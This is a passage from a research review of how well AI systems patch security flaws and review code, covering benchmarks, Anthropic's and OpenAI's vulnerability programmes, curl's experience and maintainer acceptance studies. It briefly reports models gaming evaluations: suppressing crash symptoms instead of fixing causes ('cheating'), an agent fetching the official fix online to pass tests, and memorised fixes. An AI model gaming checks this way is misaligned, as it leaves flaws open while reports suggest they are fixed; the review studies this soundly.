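Developers' tests check whether a patch matches the developers' intentions as well as whether it is secure, so attacking the patched program gives more direct evidence about security. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used one agent to write patches and another to attack them, on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a different working attack on the same vulnerability after the patch had blocked the original one. The evaluation software ran each attack to confirm that it worked, so these failures don't depend on anyone's opinion of the code.

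The true share of incomplete patches may be higher than 41%, because failing to find a new attack doesn't prove that a patch is sound. But some of the new attacks might also have worked against the developers' official fixes, so the figure doesn't measure how much worse AI patches are than human ones.

Iranmanesh and colleagues also scored finished patches against attacks that neither agent had seen. When Claude Code patched once from the same report of the flaw, it blocked 78.1% of the attacks that the official fix blocks. Repeated rounds of attacking the patch to find faults and then repairing them raised this to 84.7%, but about 15% of the attacks still succeeded.

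Meta's *Introducing AutoPatchBench* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark that tries to automatically catch incomplete patches for crashes in C and C++ programs. After the usual checks, the benchmark feeds the patched program many new inputs. It then runs the patched program alongside the developers' version and compares their internal states. Meta's software reports how many patches pass each stage, so readers can see how much of a score depends on the later checks. Meta found that models sometimes suppressed the symptom of a bug without fixing the cause, which it calls "cheating".

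Shi and colleagues point out that this oracle can err in both directions. An equally good patch may leave the program in a different internal state, and a patch that introduces a related vulnerability may leave it in a matching one. Their own benchmark doesn't compare internal states, and it counts some shallow patches, which only suppress the symptom, as successes. The 87.1% that GPT-5.4 scored when given the PoC may therefore include some shallow patches. Shi and colleagues call such patches "a small fraction" without giving a number, and advise treating agents' patches as candidates for review.

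In August 2026, the security company 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* sorted 6,080 patches by outcome. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had written the patches for six recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Of these patches, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly, 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved, and 53.9% failed to fix it or introduced a new vulnerability. More than a third of the successful patches blocked the proof-of-concept exploit but didn't fix the root cause, which suggests that some of these fixes are fragile.

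These results are much worse than the benchmark scores, but they don't describe ordinary use. The study covered only six vulnerabilities, and the rate of clean fixes varied considerably between them. Some of the prompts deliberately mixed correct and incorrect information, because the study was about how much the quality of a report matters. The percentages are also shares of all patches, not just those that passed a test.

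Four other studies do start with patches that had passed some check and then apply a stricter one.

| Study | Check already passed | Stricter check | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Original PoC | Related inputs and normal behaviour | about 55% |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | Original attack | Search for another attack | 59% of runs |
| DARPA contest study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Automatic checks | Two human reviewers | 62% |
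| Le and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | PoC | Developer's test | 67% |

The results are closer than the methods would suggest, which may be partly luck. The models date from early 2025 to 2026, and each set of vulnerabilities has its own bias. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies away from where the program crashes, which makes shallow patches more likely. Le and colleagues needed bugs with good tests, so they probably over-represent well-maintained projects. None of the four studies used a random sample of vulnerabilities, so "about 60%" is a fair summary of these benchmarks but only a rough guess for other software.

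Rates on new vulnerabilities could also be lower, since benchmarks reuse old flaws whose fixes are public. In one of Le and colleagues' runs, an agent with web access fetched the developers' patch and followed it, and its own patch passed every test. Le and colleagues also surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets and found that none blocked internet access at the network level. Six kept the project's full history, where an agent can look up the fix. Models may also remember fixes from training. Shen and colleagues compared the wording and logic of agents' patches with the originals and flagged about one in four as memorised. A memorised patch may be correct, but it is little evidence of how the agent would handle a flaw that nobody has fixed before. Shi and colleagues' end-to-end scores were about the same for old and new vulnerabilities, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

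### Can AI tell a right patch from a wrong one?

AI models' many bad patches would matter less if the models could reliably recognise them. The most direct evidence on whether they can comes from a June 2026 benchmark by the security company Mobb, which Lbath and colleagues cite. In it, a language model judging fixes for published vulnerabilities agreed with a careful human reading on 85% of them.

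How useful a judge with 85% accuracy is depends on which patches it gets wrong. Suppose 100 patches stop the known crash and 67 of them are correct, as in Le and colleagues' results for Opus 4.7. If all 15 of the judge's errors are good patches that it rejects, it accepts 52 patches, all of them correct. If all 15 are bad patches that it accepts, it accepts 82 patches, of which 15 (18%) are wrong. Even this worst case is better than having no judge, when 33% would be wrong. But the 85% figure combines two errors that are very different for a maintainer: rejecting a good patch, and accepting a bad one that leaves a vulnerability everyone believes is fixed.

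The judge's agreement rate also depends on how many of the patches were correct. If 85% were correct, a judge that approved everything would reach 85% agreement without any skill. To measure skill, evaluators need both the share of correct patches that the judge accepts and the share of wrong ones that it rejects.

Wei and colleagues tried using AI models to judge patches for PatchEval and found them too unreliable to replace running the code. The models often missed syntax errors, and superficial similarity to the developers' fix misled them. The second problem is more serious, because a patch can match the official fix in almost every line and still leave the vulnerability open, while a syntax error is easy to catch when the program fails to build or run. These experiments date from 2025, and newer models are probably better judges.

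Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) calls expert review usually reliable but too slow for the number of vulnerabilities waiting for repair. Wei and colleagues call it subjective and often inconsistent. If two careful reviewers would disagree about some patches, no judge model could agree with both, which may explain part of the missing 15%.

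An agent that attacks a patch avoids some of these problems, because a working attack shows that the patch is incomplete regardless of a reader's opinion of the code. But the agent can't show that a patch is correct, and it won't detect a broken feature like the one in PHP. Shi and colleagues suggest adding a judge model to their tests to catch some of what attacks miss.

Lbath and colleagues consider patch checking the least measured of the four tasks in their survey. Since October 2025, companies have described agents that check their own patches, but most of the evidence comes from the agents' developers. Without a separate rate for each kind of error, outsiders can't tell how many bad patches such an agent accepts or how many good ones it rejects.

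### How often human fixes are incomplete

Human programmers also release fixes that don't fully work. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined 4,080 security fixes from 682 open-source projects. About 7% of them failed to remove the vulnerability completely, according to Lbath and colleagues. Even projects with strict procedures make such mistakes. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) analyses 2,626 cases from the kernel.

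The 7% of human fixes that were incomplete can't be compared directly with the 33% to 45% of AI patches that failed the stricter checks. Projects had already accepted the human fixes, while most of the AI patches were drafts that no maintainer had seen. A review before release would presumably have stopped some of the bad ones. The 7% also includes only fixes that left part of the vulnerability in place. A patch like the defensive one for `range()`, which removes the vulnerability but breaks a feature, would count as a failure in Le and colleagues' study but not toward the 7%.

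Incomplete human fixes can also stay hidden for a long time. Iranmanesh and colleagues found attacks that still worked after the developers' official fixes. Projects later closed 14 of these gaps, one of them nine and a half years after the original fix. A study of past fixes can easily miss gaps that nobody has found yet, so the real rate of incomplete human fixes is probably above 7%.

A fair comparison would put human and AI patches for the same vulnerabilities through the same attacks and the same tests of normal behaviour. Iranmanesh and colleagues come closest to this. Claude Code's single-attempt patches missed 21.9% of the attacks that the official, human-written fixes block, but stopped 42.1% of the attacks that the official fixes let through. These percentages don't show which patches are better overall, because Iranmanesh and colleagues sorted the attacks by whether the official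 fix stopped them, so the official fixes score 100% on one set and zero on the other by definition.

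## Why do most AI-found flaws in open-source software stay unpatched?

Most flaws that AI systems report to open-source projects have no patch yet, correct or incorrect. Somebody has to check each report, then write, review and release a fix, and AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than this later work. The low share of patched flaws is therefore mainly evidence about the people and organisations that handle reports, and much weaker evidence about how well AI writes patches.

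### Anthropic's count, stage by stage

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to the Claude Mythos Preview model to secure important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its public tally of flaws, which includes those that other Claude models found, was as follows on 2 November 2026.

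| Stage | Findings | What Anthropic counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before any checking |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms have examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that proved real, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Confirmed flaws that maintainers have been told about |
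| Reported directly | 3,225 | Findings that went to maintainers without an independent check, and may include false alarms |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer has answered |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which the project has since released a fix |

Anthropic had therefore reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, which had patched 12% of them. Findings reported directly to projects skipped the outside review, so the rows aren't successive stages of a single process.

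About 28,400 candidates, three quarters of the total, had gone to neither a reviewer nor a maintainer. Some are certainly false alarms. The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but Anthropic prioritizes flaws that look serious, so the rate may be lower for the rest. Up to 4,147 confirmed flaws had also not yet gone to maintainers through the firms. Some of these duplicate known bugs, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real flaws that it and the firms haven't had the capacity to report. It says human review is the step that limits the whole process.

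Maintainers had replied about at least two thirds of the reported but unpatched flaws, so most of the delay comes after somebody has seen the report.

The patch count doesn't show whether users have installed the patches. The tally also lists 733 public identifiers for flaws, but these can't be counted as fixes because one flaw can have two identifiers and a project can assign an identifier before it has a patch.

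### Are the patches just late?

By convention, researchers who find a vulnerability keep the details private for 90 days to give the project time to fix it. If a patch comes sooner, they wait around 45 days after its release before publishing them, so that users can install it. Anthropic reported in its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that projects had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws it had sent them, or 14%.

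Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still inside the 90-day window. Projects sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then relies on Claude to notice the change, so it probably misses some patches. Maintainers were also overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

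The 90-day window explains less now than it did in May. Anthropic had sent 1,129 unreviewed reports directly to maintainers by then, and by 2 November all of them were more than 160 days old. Lbath and colleagues count only 165 patches for direct reports of any age. Even if all of those patches were for the first 1,129 reports, projects would have fixed just 15% of them. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic later found that many of its reports duplicated one another and removed the duplicates from its totals.

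Timing may still matter a good deal for the flaws that outside firms had reviewed. The tally mixes reports from the spring with reports from the last days of October, so it doesn't give the share that projects fix within 90 days or any other fixed period.

The security writer Bruce Schneier distrusted the May figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he found it strange that projects had patched almost none of the flaws, wrote that there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details.

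Anthropic's ledger partly addresses the complaint about details. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Once the description is public, anyone can recompute the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't changed the text since. But outsiders can't use a hash to judge a finding that is still secret, and most of the ledger's 7,349 entries are still secret.

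The low share of patches isn't suspicious in itself, though, because other programmes that send out reports in large numbers have similar results.

### How reports reach the people who can fix them

Lbath and colleagues compared nine sets of reports by how they reached the code's owner. They call reports "curated" when the finder selects and prepares a limited number for each recipient, and "bulk" when the finder sends them in large numbers.

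| Programme | Date | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Built into the project's own workflow* | | | | |
| OSS-Fuzz (fixed within 90 days) | 2021 | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| *Curated, for outside maintainers* | | | | |
| Project Zero, reports from 2019 to 2021 | February 2022 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
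| *Bulk, for outside maintainers* | | | | |
| syzbot, within 90 days | 2019 to 2023 | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, after outside review | November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW | June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

(Their split of Anthropic's reports differs from the company's own by nine.)

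Many reported flaws were already going unfixed before AI bug-finding. OSS-Fuzz, Project Zero (a team of human researchers at Google) and syzbot (an automated tester for the Linux kernel) all found flaws without language models, and kernel developers fixed only 26% of syzbot's reports within 90 days.

Maintainers don't seem to ignore a report just because AI found the flaw. Projects fixed 94% of the reports from Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google, about the same share as for Project Zero's. FuzzingBrain's fix rate is lower largely because of reports that nobody had confirmed. According to FuzzingBrain, maintainers had confirmed 43 of its 62 reports and fixed 36 of those 43, or 84%.

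Lbath and colleagues warn against concluding that careful delivery gets flaws fixed, because the programmes also differ in which software they examined, how many of their reports were valid, how severe the flaws were and how long projects had had to respond. Project Zero looks for serious flaws in widely used products, often from companies with paid security teams. A finder that sends thousands of reports will include many about minor flaws, which a busy maintainer may reasonably leave for later.

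Anthropic's two rows make a somewhat better comparison because they come from the same finder. Projects fixed 25% of the reports that a firm had reviewed and 5% of those sent directly. False alarms alone probably can't explain the difference. If projects fixed a quarter of the real flaws in both groups, only about a fifth of the direct reports could be real, which is unlikely given the firms' 94% confirmation rate. Differences in severity, the age of the reports and how well they explained the problem could all contribute.

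Most publicly known vulnerabilities receive a numbered entry in an international list called CVE. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new entries from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The share of this rise due to AI is unknown. Fewer than 3% of the 2026 entries name an AI system as the finder, but most entries don't name any tool.

Fixes did not get noticeably slower. In a sample from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software companies, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the last few weeks of data was 148 days, but that covers only 28 cases. Google's Chrome browser team took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders in 2020 to 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Those whose reports credited an AI system took 16 to 26 days.

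The steady median covers only flaws that somebody fixed, not reports left untouched, so projects could still be falling behind. The Zero Day Initiative sample also contains no reports that credit an AI system, and it mostly concerns software companies with a deadline to meet. The records are consistent with owners fixing flaws at the usual speed once they start, while a growing number of reports elsewhere have nobody working on them.

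### Why a better finder can make the backlog longer

Suppose a project receives four valid reports a week and can complete five fixes a week, so it keeps up. If an AI finder raises the number of valid reports to 12 a week, the project falls behind by seven a week and has 364 unfixed flaws after a year. Even if every report is accurate and well written, the backlog will grow unless the project can complete more fixes.

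Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, turns this argument into a mathematical model. Let *a* be the average number of new flaws that need fixing each week and *μ* the largest number that the team can fix. The backlog stays under control in the long run only if

*a < μ*

The arrival rate *a* depends on how fast the finder works and how many hidden flaws are left. Most software keeps changing, and the changes introduce new flaws. Without new flaws, the finder would eventually run out and the queue would shrink. Some practitioners expect the current surge to end once AI has searched existing code, but Lbath and colleagues see no sign of that yet. In the software whose age they could establish, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in July to October 2026 as in 2025.

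Overload can also make a team worse at choosing what to fix first. In Faghani's model, the quality of triage, the sorting of reports by urgency, is 1 as long as the team can handle the load. Above that point it falls to

*1 / (1 + γ(L − 1))*

where *L* is the number of reports divided by the number the team can sort, and *γ* sets how badly overload hurts. With *γ* = 1, twice the manageable load halves the quality of triage, so dangerous flaws wait longer behind trivial ones.

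Faghani then simulated a network of 260 computer systems in which AI made the discovery of flaws eight times faster. Doubling repair capacity left an average of 0.33 open flaws per system, compared with 0.88 in a scenario that changed only how the systems were connected. The simulation used assumed values, not data from a real organisation. The condition *a < μ* doesn't depend on those values, but checking whether a particular project meets it requires that project's records.

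The same argument applies to money. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, use "bugonomics" for the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. Their formula for the cost of one accepted fix is, in words:

**(finding + checking + preparing fixes + maintainers' review and release) ÷ number of real vulnerabilities**

AI has made finding flaws much cheaper. If the other costs stay the same, they soon make up most of the total. Pesoli and colleagues illustrate this with an early Anthropic scan of the Firefox browser, which produced 112 reports. Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities, so its staff had to check about five reports for each one. If each check takes an expert half an hour to two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking alone costs $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. They assume that running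 the model cost $5,000 to $20,000, or $227 to $909 per vulnerability. If checking is expensive, making the model free would remove less than half of the combined cost, and the calculation leaves out writing and reviewing the patches.

The hours and prices are assumptions, and nobody has published the real figures for this scan. AI can also reduce the cost of checking, for example by running each suspected attack and discarding those that fail. Pesoli and colleagues point out that open-source maintainers often do the remaining work unpaid. The companies that rely on their software may never pay for that work.

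### What the change looked like at curl

The most detailed account from maintainers who receive security reports comes from curl, a data transfer tool that Apple and Microsoft include in their operating systems. In May 2025, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that curl would ban anyone who submitted worthless AI-generated reports. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, he added that the project had not yet seen a valid security report made with AI help. Only about 5% of curl's reports in 2025 were valid, according to figures that Lbath and colleagues cite.

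At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports and moved its reporting system from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the move to GitHub a mistake, and the project returned to HackerOne in March.

By April, Stenberg said, he was getting less rubbish and many very good reports, but this "plain security report tsunami" took up hours of his day (quoted in Willison, 2026). In his weekly letter of 11 April 2026, he estimated that reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate. One of the seven that came in that week was a vulnerability. Many of the others described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation, so they were worth reading but weren't urgent.

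In July, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month and used part of the time to review improvements that security work had delayed. Security work soon returned, and in October the project brought a release forward to fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

Soon afterwards, curl signed up for a free scanning service from Anthropic, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, lists the maintainers' verdicts:

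- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- Thirty-six were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability that it warned about.

Anthropic's model had therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but the maintainers classed only five (11%) as vulnerabilities. Part of the difference is because curl has been raising its threshold for calling a minor problem a vulnerability. Other projects report much higher agreement. Lbath and colleagues cite 97% for wolfSSL, a cryptography library.

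Many of the 45 reports included a suggested patch. A few of these patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a developer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. The sample is small and informal, but it comes from people who know the code and didn't help build the AI.

Eleven of the 41 real problems were still open when Stenberg wrote his account later in November. The project had apparently dealt with the other 30 within weeks, although they arrived in bulk and most were minor. That is far better than the 5% for Anthropic's direct reports in general. Curl had asked for the scan, has several experienced maintainers and a full-time lead developer, and had published the reports so that anyone could help. Responding quickly still took effort, and Stenberg wrote that curl might leave the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

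### Would AI-written patches clear the backlog?

Anthropic's tally doesn't record whether a report came with a patch or who wrote the eventual fix, so its 12% figure can't show how well AI fixes flaws. Some of the unpatched flaws may have a good patch waiting for review, and maintainers may consider others harmless.

On benchmarks, recent agents given a proof of concept write patches that pass the tests for most flaws, so a first draft should usually be easy to get. But many patches that pass the tests are still wrong, so a maintainer has to study each draft before accepting it, and reviewing a bad draft can take longer than writing a correct patch.

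Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits launched in June 2026, partly tests what happens when patches come with the reports. Each project gets a week of a security engineer's time, and the engineers use OpenAI's models to find flaws and prepare patches. They check every finding by hand before a maintainer sees it because, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Patch the Planet* (2026), the models also produce many false alarms.

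By early November, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Its figures divide the repair process into two steps:

- Writing the patch: 679 of the 2,055 issues had one (33%).
- Accepting the patch: maintainers had merged 472 of those 679 into their projects (70%), and the other 207 were still open.

Patches were available for 33% of the issues, and maintainers merged 70% of those patches, so 23% of the issues were fixed. Most of the unfixed issues had no patch, so merging every available patch would have raised the share fixed only to 33%. The tally has no category for rejected patches, so the 70% figure may overstate the quality of the patches.

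This suggests that more patches would help, but it probably does not mean that 70% of all flaws would be fixed if every report included one. The engineers may have started with the flaws that were easiest to fix or that maintainers cared about most. The programme also began with a higher proportion of patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the programme submitted 64 proposed changes and 51 issue reports to 19 projects in its first week, while many other findings remained private. By November, twice as many issues lacked a patch as had one.

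Professional engineers using some of the strongest available models had still not produced patches for most of the flaws they had confirmed. If those models could write reliable patches with little supervision, fewer flaws would presumably lack patches. But the engineers have only a week for each project, and some maintainers may prefer to write their own fixes, so limited AI ability is only one possible cause.

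Organisations that own the code have fixed many more flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in a single Firefox release. In April 2026 it shipped 423 security fixes from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, more than 100 people contributed code, and others removed duplicate findings, tested fixes and managed the releases. It describes people writing and reviewing patches and doesn't mention any written by AI. This is good evidence that a well-staffed organisation can handle a large number of AI findings, but not that AI can fix them. Mozilla also doesn't report how many flaws are still waiting, so its fix rate can't be compared with Anthropic's 12%.

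OpenAI's Defense Factory is a better test of AI-written patches. Its published results, including the 0.53% of fixes later reversed, come from OpenAI's own systems, although Lbath and colleagues describe it as a service for partners. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that AI agents generated all the patches. The agents reproduced each flaw in a working copy of the software and tested whether the patch fixed it without breaking anything else. People then reviewed the results.

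Even so, the work needed more than 250 people. They had to establish which team owned each faulty system, remove duplicates (37% of the findings) and confirm that patches had reached the machines in use. Follow-up checks showed that some patches hadn't. OpenAI doesn't give the number of fixes or the share of findings fixed. A low reversal rate also doesn't prove that the patches were complete.

In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses in 2026, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source projects had patched only 75 of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. The two counts cover different kinds of flaw, and nobody has published how many of the 2,100 patches were correct. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.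 The CVE list shows a similar pattern. Entries that software makers issued for their own products rose 2.8 times in 2026, while those from third parties rose 1.6 times.

Outside maintainers have accepted some AI-written patches, including 72 from Google's CodeMender, which checks that each patch fixes the root cause without side effects and sends on only those that pass. But 72 is far fewer than the 5,087 findings Anthropic has reported, and the count leaves out patches that failed.

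Lbath and colleagues recommend that finders send only confirmed reports, each with a proposed fix, and that funders pay for review and patches before paying for more findings. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* later announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, on top of $4 million in earlier donations. The fund consists of credits for using Claude, which projects can spend on checking reports and drafting patches, but not on wages for the people who decide whether a patch is safe to release.

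## Does AI code review repair defects as well as it spots them?

In a November 2026 benchmark, the best AI reviewers found about a third of the known defects in proposed code changes. Studies of code review don't show how well the same systems would repair those defects, because each study measures either the review comments or the code edits. In the closest thing to a direct comparison, which used short puzzle programs instead of real projects, AI models recognised a faulty program more often than they could repair it. The size of the difference depended on how much proof of the fault the researchers required.

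Most software projects don't accept a change until someone other than its author has read it. The author proposes the change in a pull request, and reviewers see a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. An AI reviewer reads the diff, and often other files in the project, then comments on particular lines. Some AI reviewers also propose an edit, which the author can apply with a click. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a design in which one agent writes the comments, a second agent writes patches for them, and the author approves or rejects each patch.

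Reviewers mostly look for ordinary bugs, not security flaws. Suppose someone adds a page to the badge program that shows the average wait at the desk, calculated by dividing the total waiting time by the number of visitors served. The page crashes if someone opens it before anyone has been served, because the program then divides by zero. A reviewer that comments "this fails when nobody has been served" has detected the defect. Its suggested edit might stop the crash by showing a wait of zero minutes, but that could still be the wrong fix, because the organisers may have wanted the page to say that there is no data yet.

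### How many defects do AI reviewers catch?

Scoring a review comment means deciding whether it describes the known defect. Older benchmarks compare its wording with a human reviewer's comment, using measures such as BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases. "This fails when nobody has been served" and "guard against an empty queue" would score close to zero, although both point to the same bug. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which presents a benchmark for reviews that take several rounds, warns that such measures miss valid comments that are worded differently. Newer benchmarks use a language model to judge whether the comment identifies the defect. Researchers then have to check the model's judgments against people's, and several of the studies listed in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) used only two or three people.

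Human reviewers also disagree about style and design, so their comments are an uncertain standard. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using bugs that somebody later had to fix. The researchers started from SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from Python projects and the developers' fixes. They traced the lines each fix changed back to the pull request that introduced them. The AI reviewer sees that earlier pull request and has a chance to catch the bug before it enters the project. The researchers dropped bugs that a model judged impossible to spot from the code and bugs that they couldn't trace to a single pull request, which left 584 cases. They tested nine reviewers on the 174 cases that belong to SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human experts had checked.

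Three AI judges scored every comment. The detection rate is the share of the 174 defects that at least one comment identified, so it is a form of recall with one known bug per pull request. The usefulness rate is the share of comments that either identify the known defect or make another valid suggestion. It resembles precision but is more lenient, because a valid comment about style counts as much as one that identifies the bug.

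When the models criticised and revised their own reviews before submitting them, GPT-5-mini detected 33.7% of the defects and GPT-5.2 detected 33.0%. Revision helped every model by about 3 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model and the judge. The same two models caught nearly half of the high-severity defects but only about a quarter of the medium-severity ones. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, detected 8.1% of the known defects, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by the usefulness of its comments would badly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

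Current systems probably detect more than a third of the bugs. GPT-5.2 is well behind OpenAI's newest models, and the simpler setups made only one pass over the diff. A reviewer may also have found a real bug other than the labelled one, which counts towards usefulness but not detection. But removing the bugs that looked undetectable made the test easier. The judges also add uncertainty. One agreed with the majority of three expert developers on 71.7% of 60 sampled reviews, and the developers often disagreed with one another. Pereira and colleagues advise comparing reviewers under the same judge, because the absolute scores depend on the judge.

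### What happens to comments and suggested edits?

In real projects nobody has a list of the defects, so researchers usually count how many comments lead to a change. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 22,000 comments from 16 popular AI review tools in 178 GitHub projects. How often programmers acted on the comments varied widely between tools. Short comments, comments that included code, and comments from manually started reviews were more likely to lead to a change.

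Including code may make a comment easier to act on. But Sun and colleagues observed existing projects and didn't run an experiment, so the tools may have included code more often when the problem was simple. People who start a review by hand are presumably also readier to act on it. And a programmer can respond to a comment with a different fix from the AI's, so these counts are better evidence of whether the comments were worth reading than of whether the AI could repair anything.

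Meta has published more detailed figures on the edits themselves. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, describe a system in which human reviewers find the problems and an AI model writes the patches. This separates correction from detection, since the model receives a person's comment and the lines it refers to. Each comment goes through four steps:

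1. A classifier decides whether the comment asks for a change to the code.
2. The model writes a patch.
3. Automatic checks build the program, run its tests and look for common mistakes. The author sees the patch if it passes, or if a reviewer approves it.
4. The author applies the patch or ignores it.

With Meta's best model, a version of Llama trained on 64,000 pairs of comments and patches, programmers applied a patch for 19.7% of the comments that asked for a change. On a separate test set of 206 comments, the model's patch produced exactly the same file as the programmer's own fix 68% of the time. This is a demanding standard, because a patch fails even if it only gives a variable a different name.

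The 68% and the 19.7% differ so much mainly because they measure different things. Experts selected the 206 comments for clear instructions and accurate fixes, while comments in daily use include vague ones. The 19.7% also leaves out patches that failed the checks, that the author never looked at, or that the author rewrote before using. Many of the unused patches may have been correct. Google has described a similar system, which it tested on 100 hand-picked pairs, according to Maddila and colleagues.

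Suggested edits also take time to check. In a randomised trial at Meta, reviewers who could see patches from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, spent 6.7% longer looking at each change. When Meta showed the patches only to code authors by default, any remaining slowdown was too small to distinguish from chance. However, fewer people may then look closely at the patches.

An accepted suggestion isn't necessarily correct. A programmer who accepts an edit has decided that it looks right, perhaps without trying it on unusual inputs. The programmer who wrote the waiting-time page might accept the edit that shows zero minutes because it stops the crash. Many accepted edits may also have nothing to do with defects. In Meta's tests, GPT-4o did well on jobs such as renaming variables and tidying loops, so a system could reach a high acceptance rate mostly through easy cosmetic changes. Rejection doesn't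 prove that an edit would have failed, either. One of GPT-4o's patches did what the reviewer had asked but used an outdated function, which is a good reason to reject it even if it would have worked.

### Would a maintainer accept the repair?

A stricter test is whether the people who maintain a project would accept the AI's patch. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review AI patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In these tasks, an agent receives a description of a problem and hidden tests check its patch. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests.

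METR also had the maintainers review 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

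Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but the maintainers rejected others only because they were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. The agents also had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do considerably better.

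Automatic tests also reject good patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the company's reasons for no longer reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the descriptions of 59.4% of them:

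- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the solution. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description hadn't asked for. In one case, the developers had fixed three problems at once, the description covered only one of them, and the tests checked all three.
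- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI later explained that developers write such tests to check one specific change, not to define what every correct solution must do. The same problem affects developers' tests for security patches.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which were the hardest for o3. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the audit didn't cover the other 362. METR's maintainers also reviewed some patches that had failed the tests, and found a valid one for only one of 27 issues. This is compatible with OpenAI's result because METR's sample was small and wasn't limited to the hardest tasks, and because a patch can fix the bug, fail an unfair test and still be too untidy to merge.

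OpenAI's second reason was memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them referred to the release notes of a later version of the software. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of the original fixes when another model prompted them about particular tasks.

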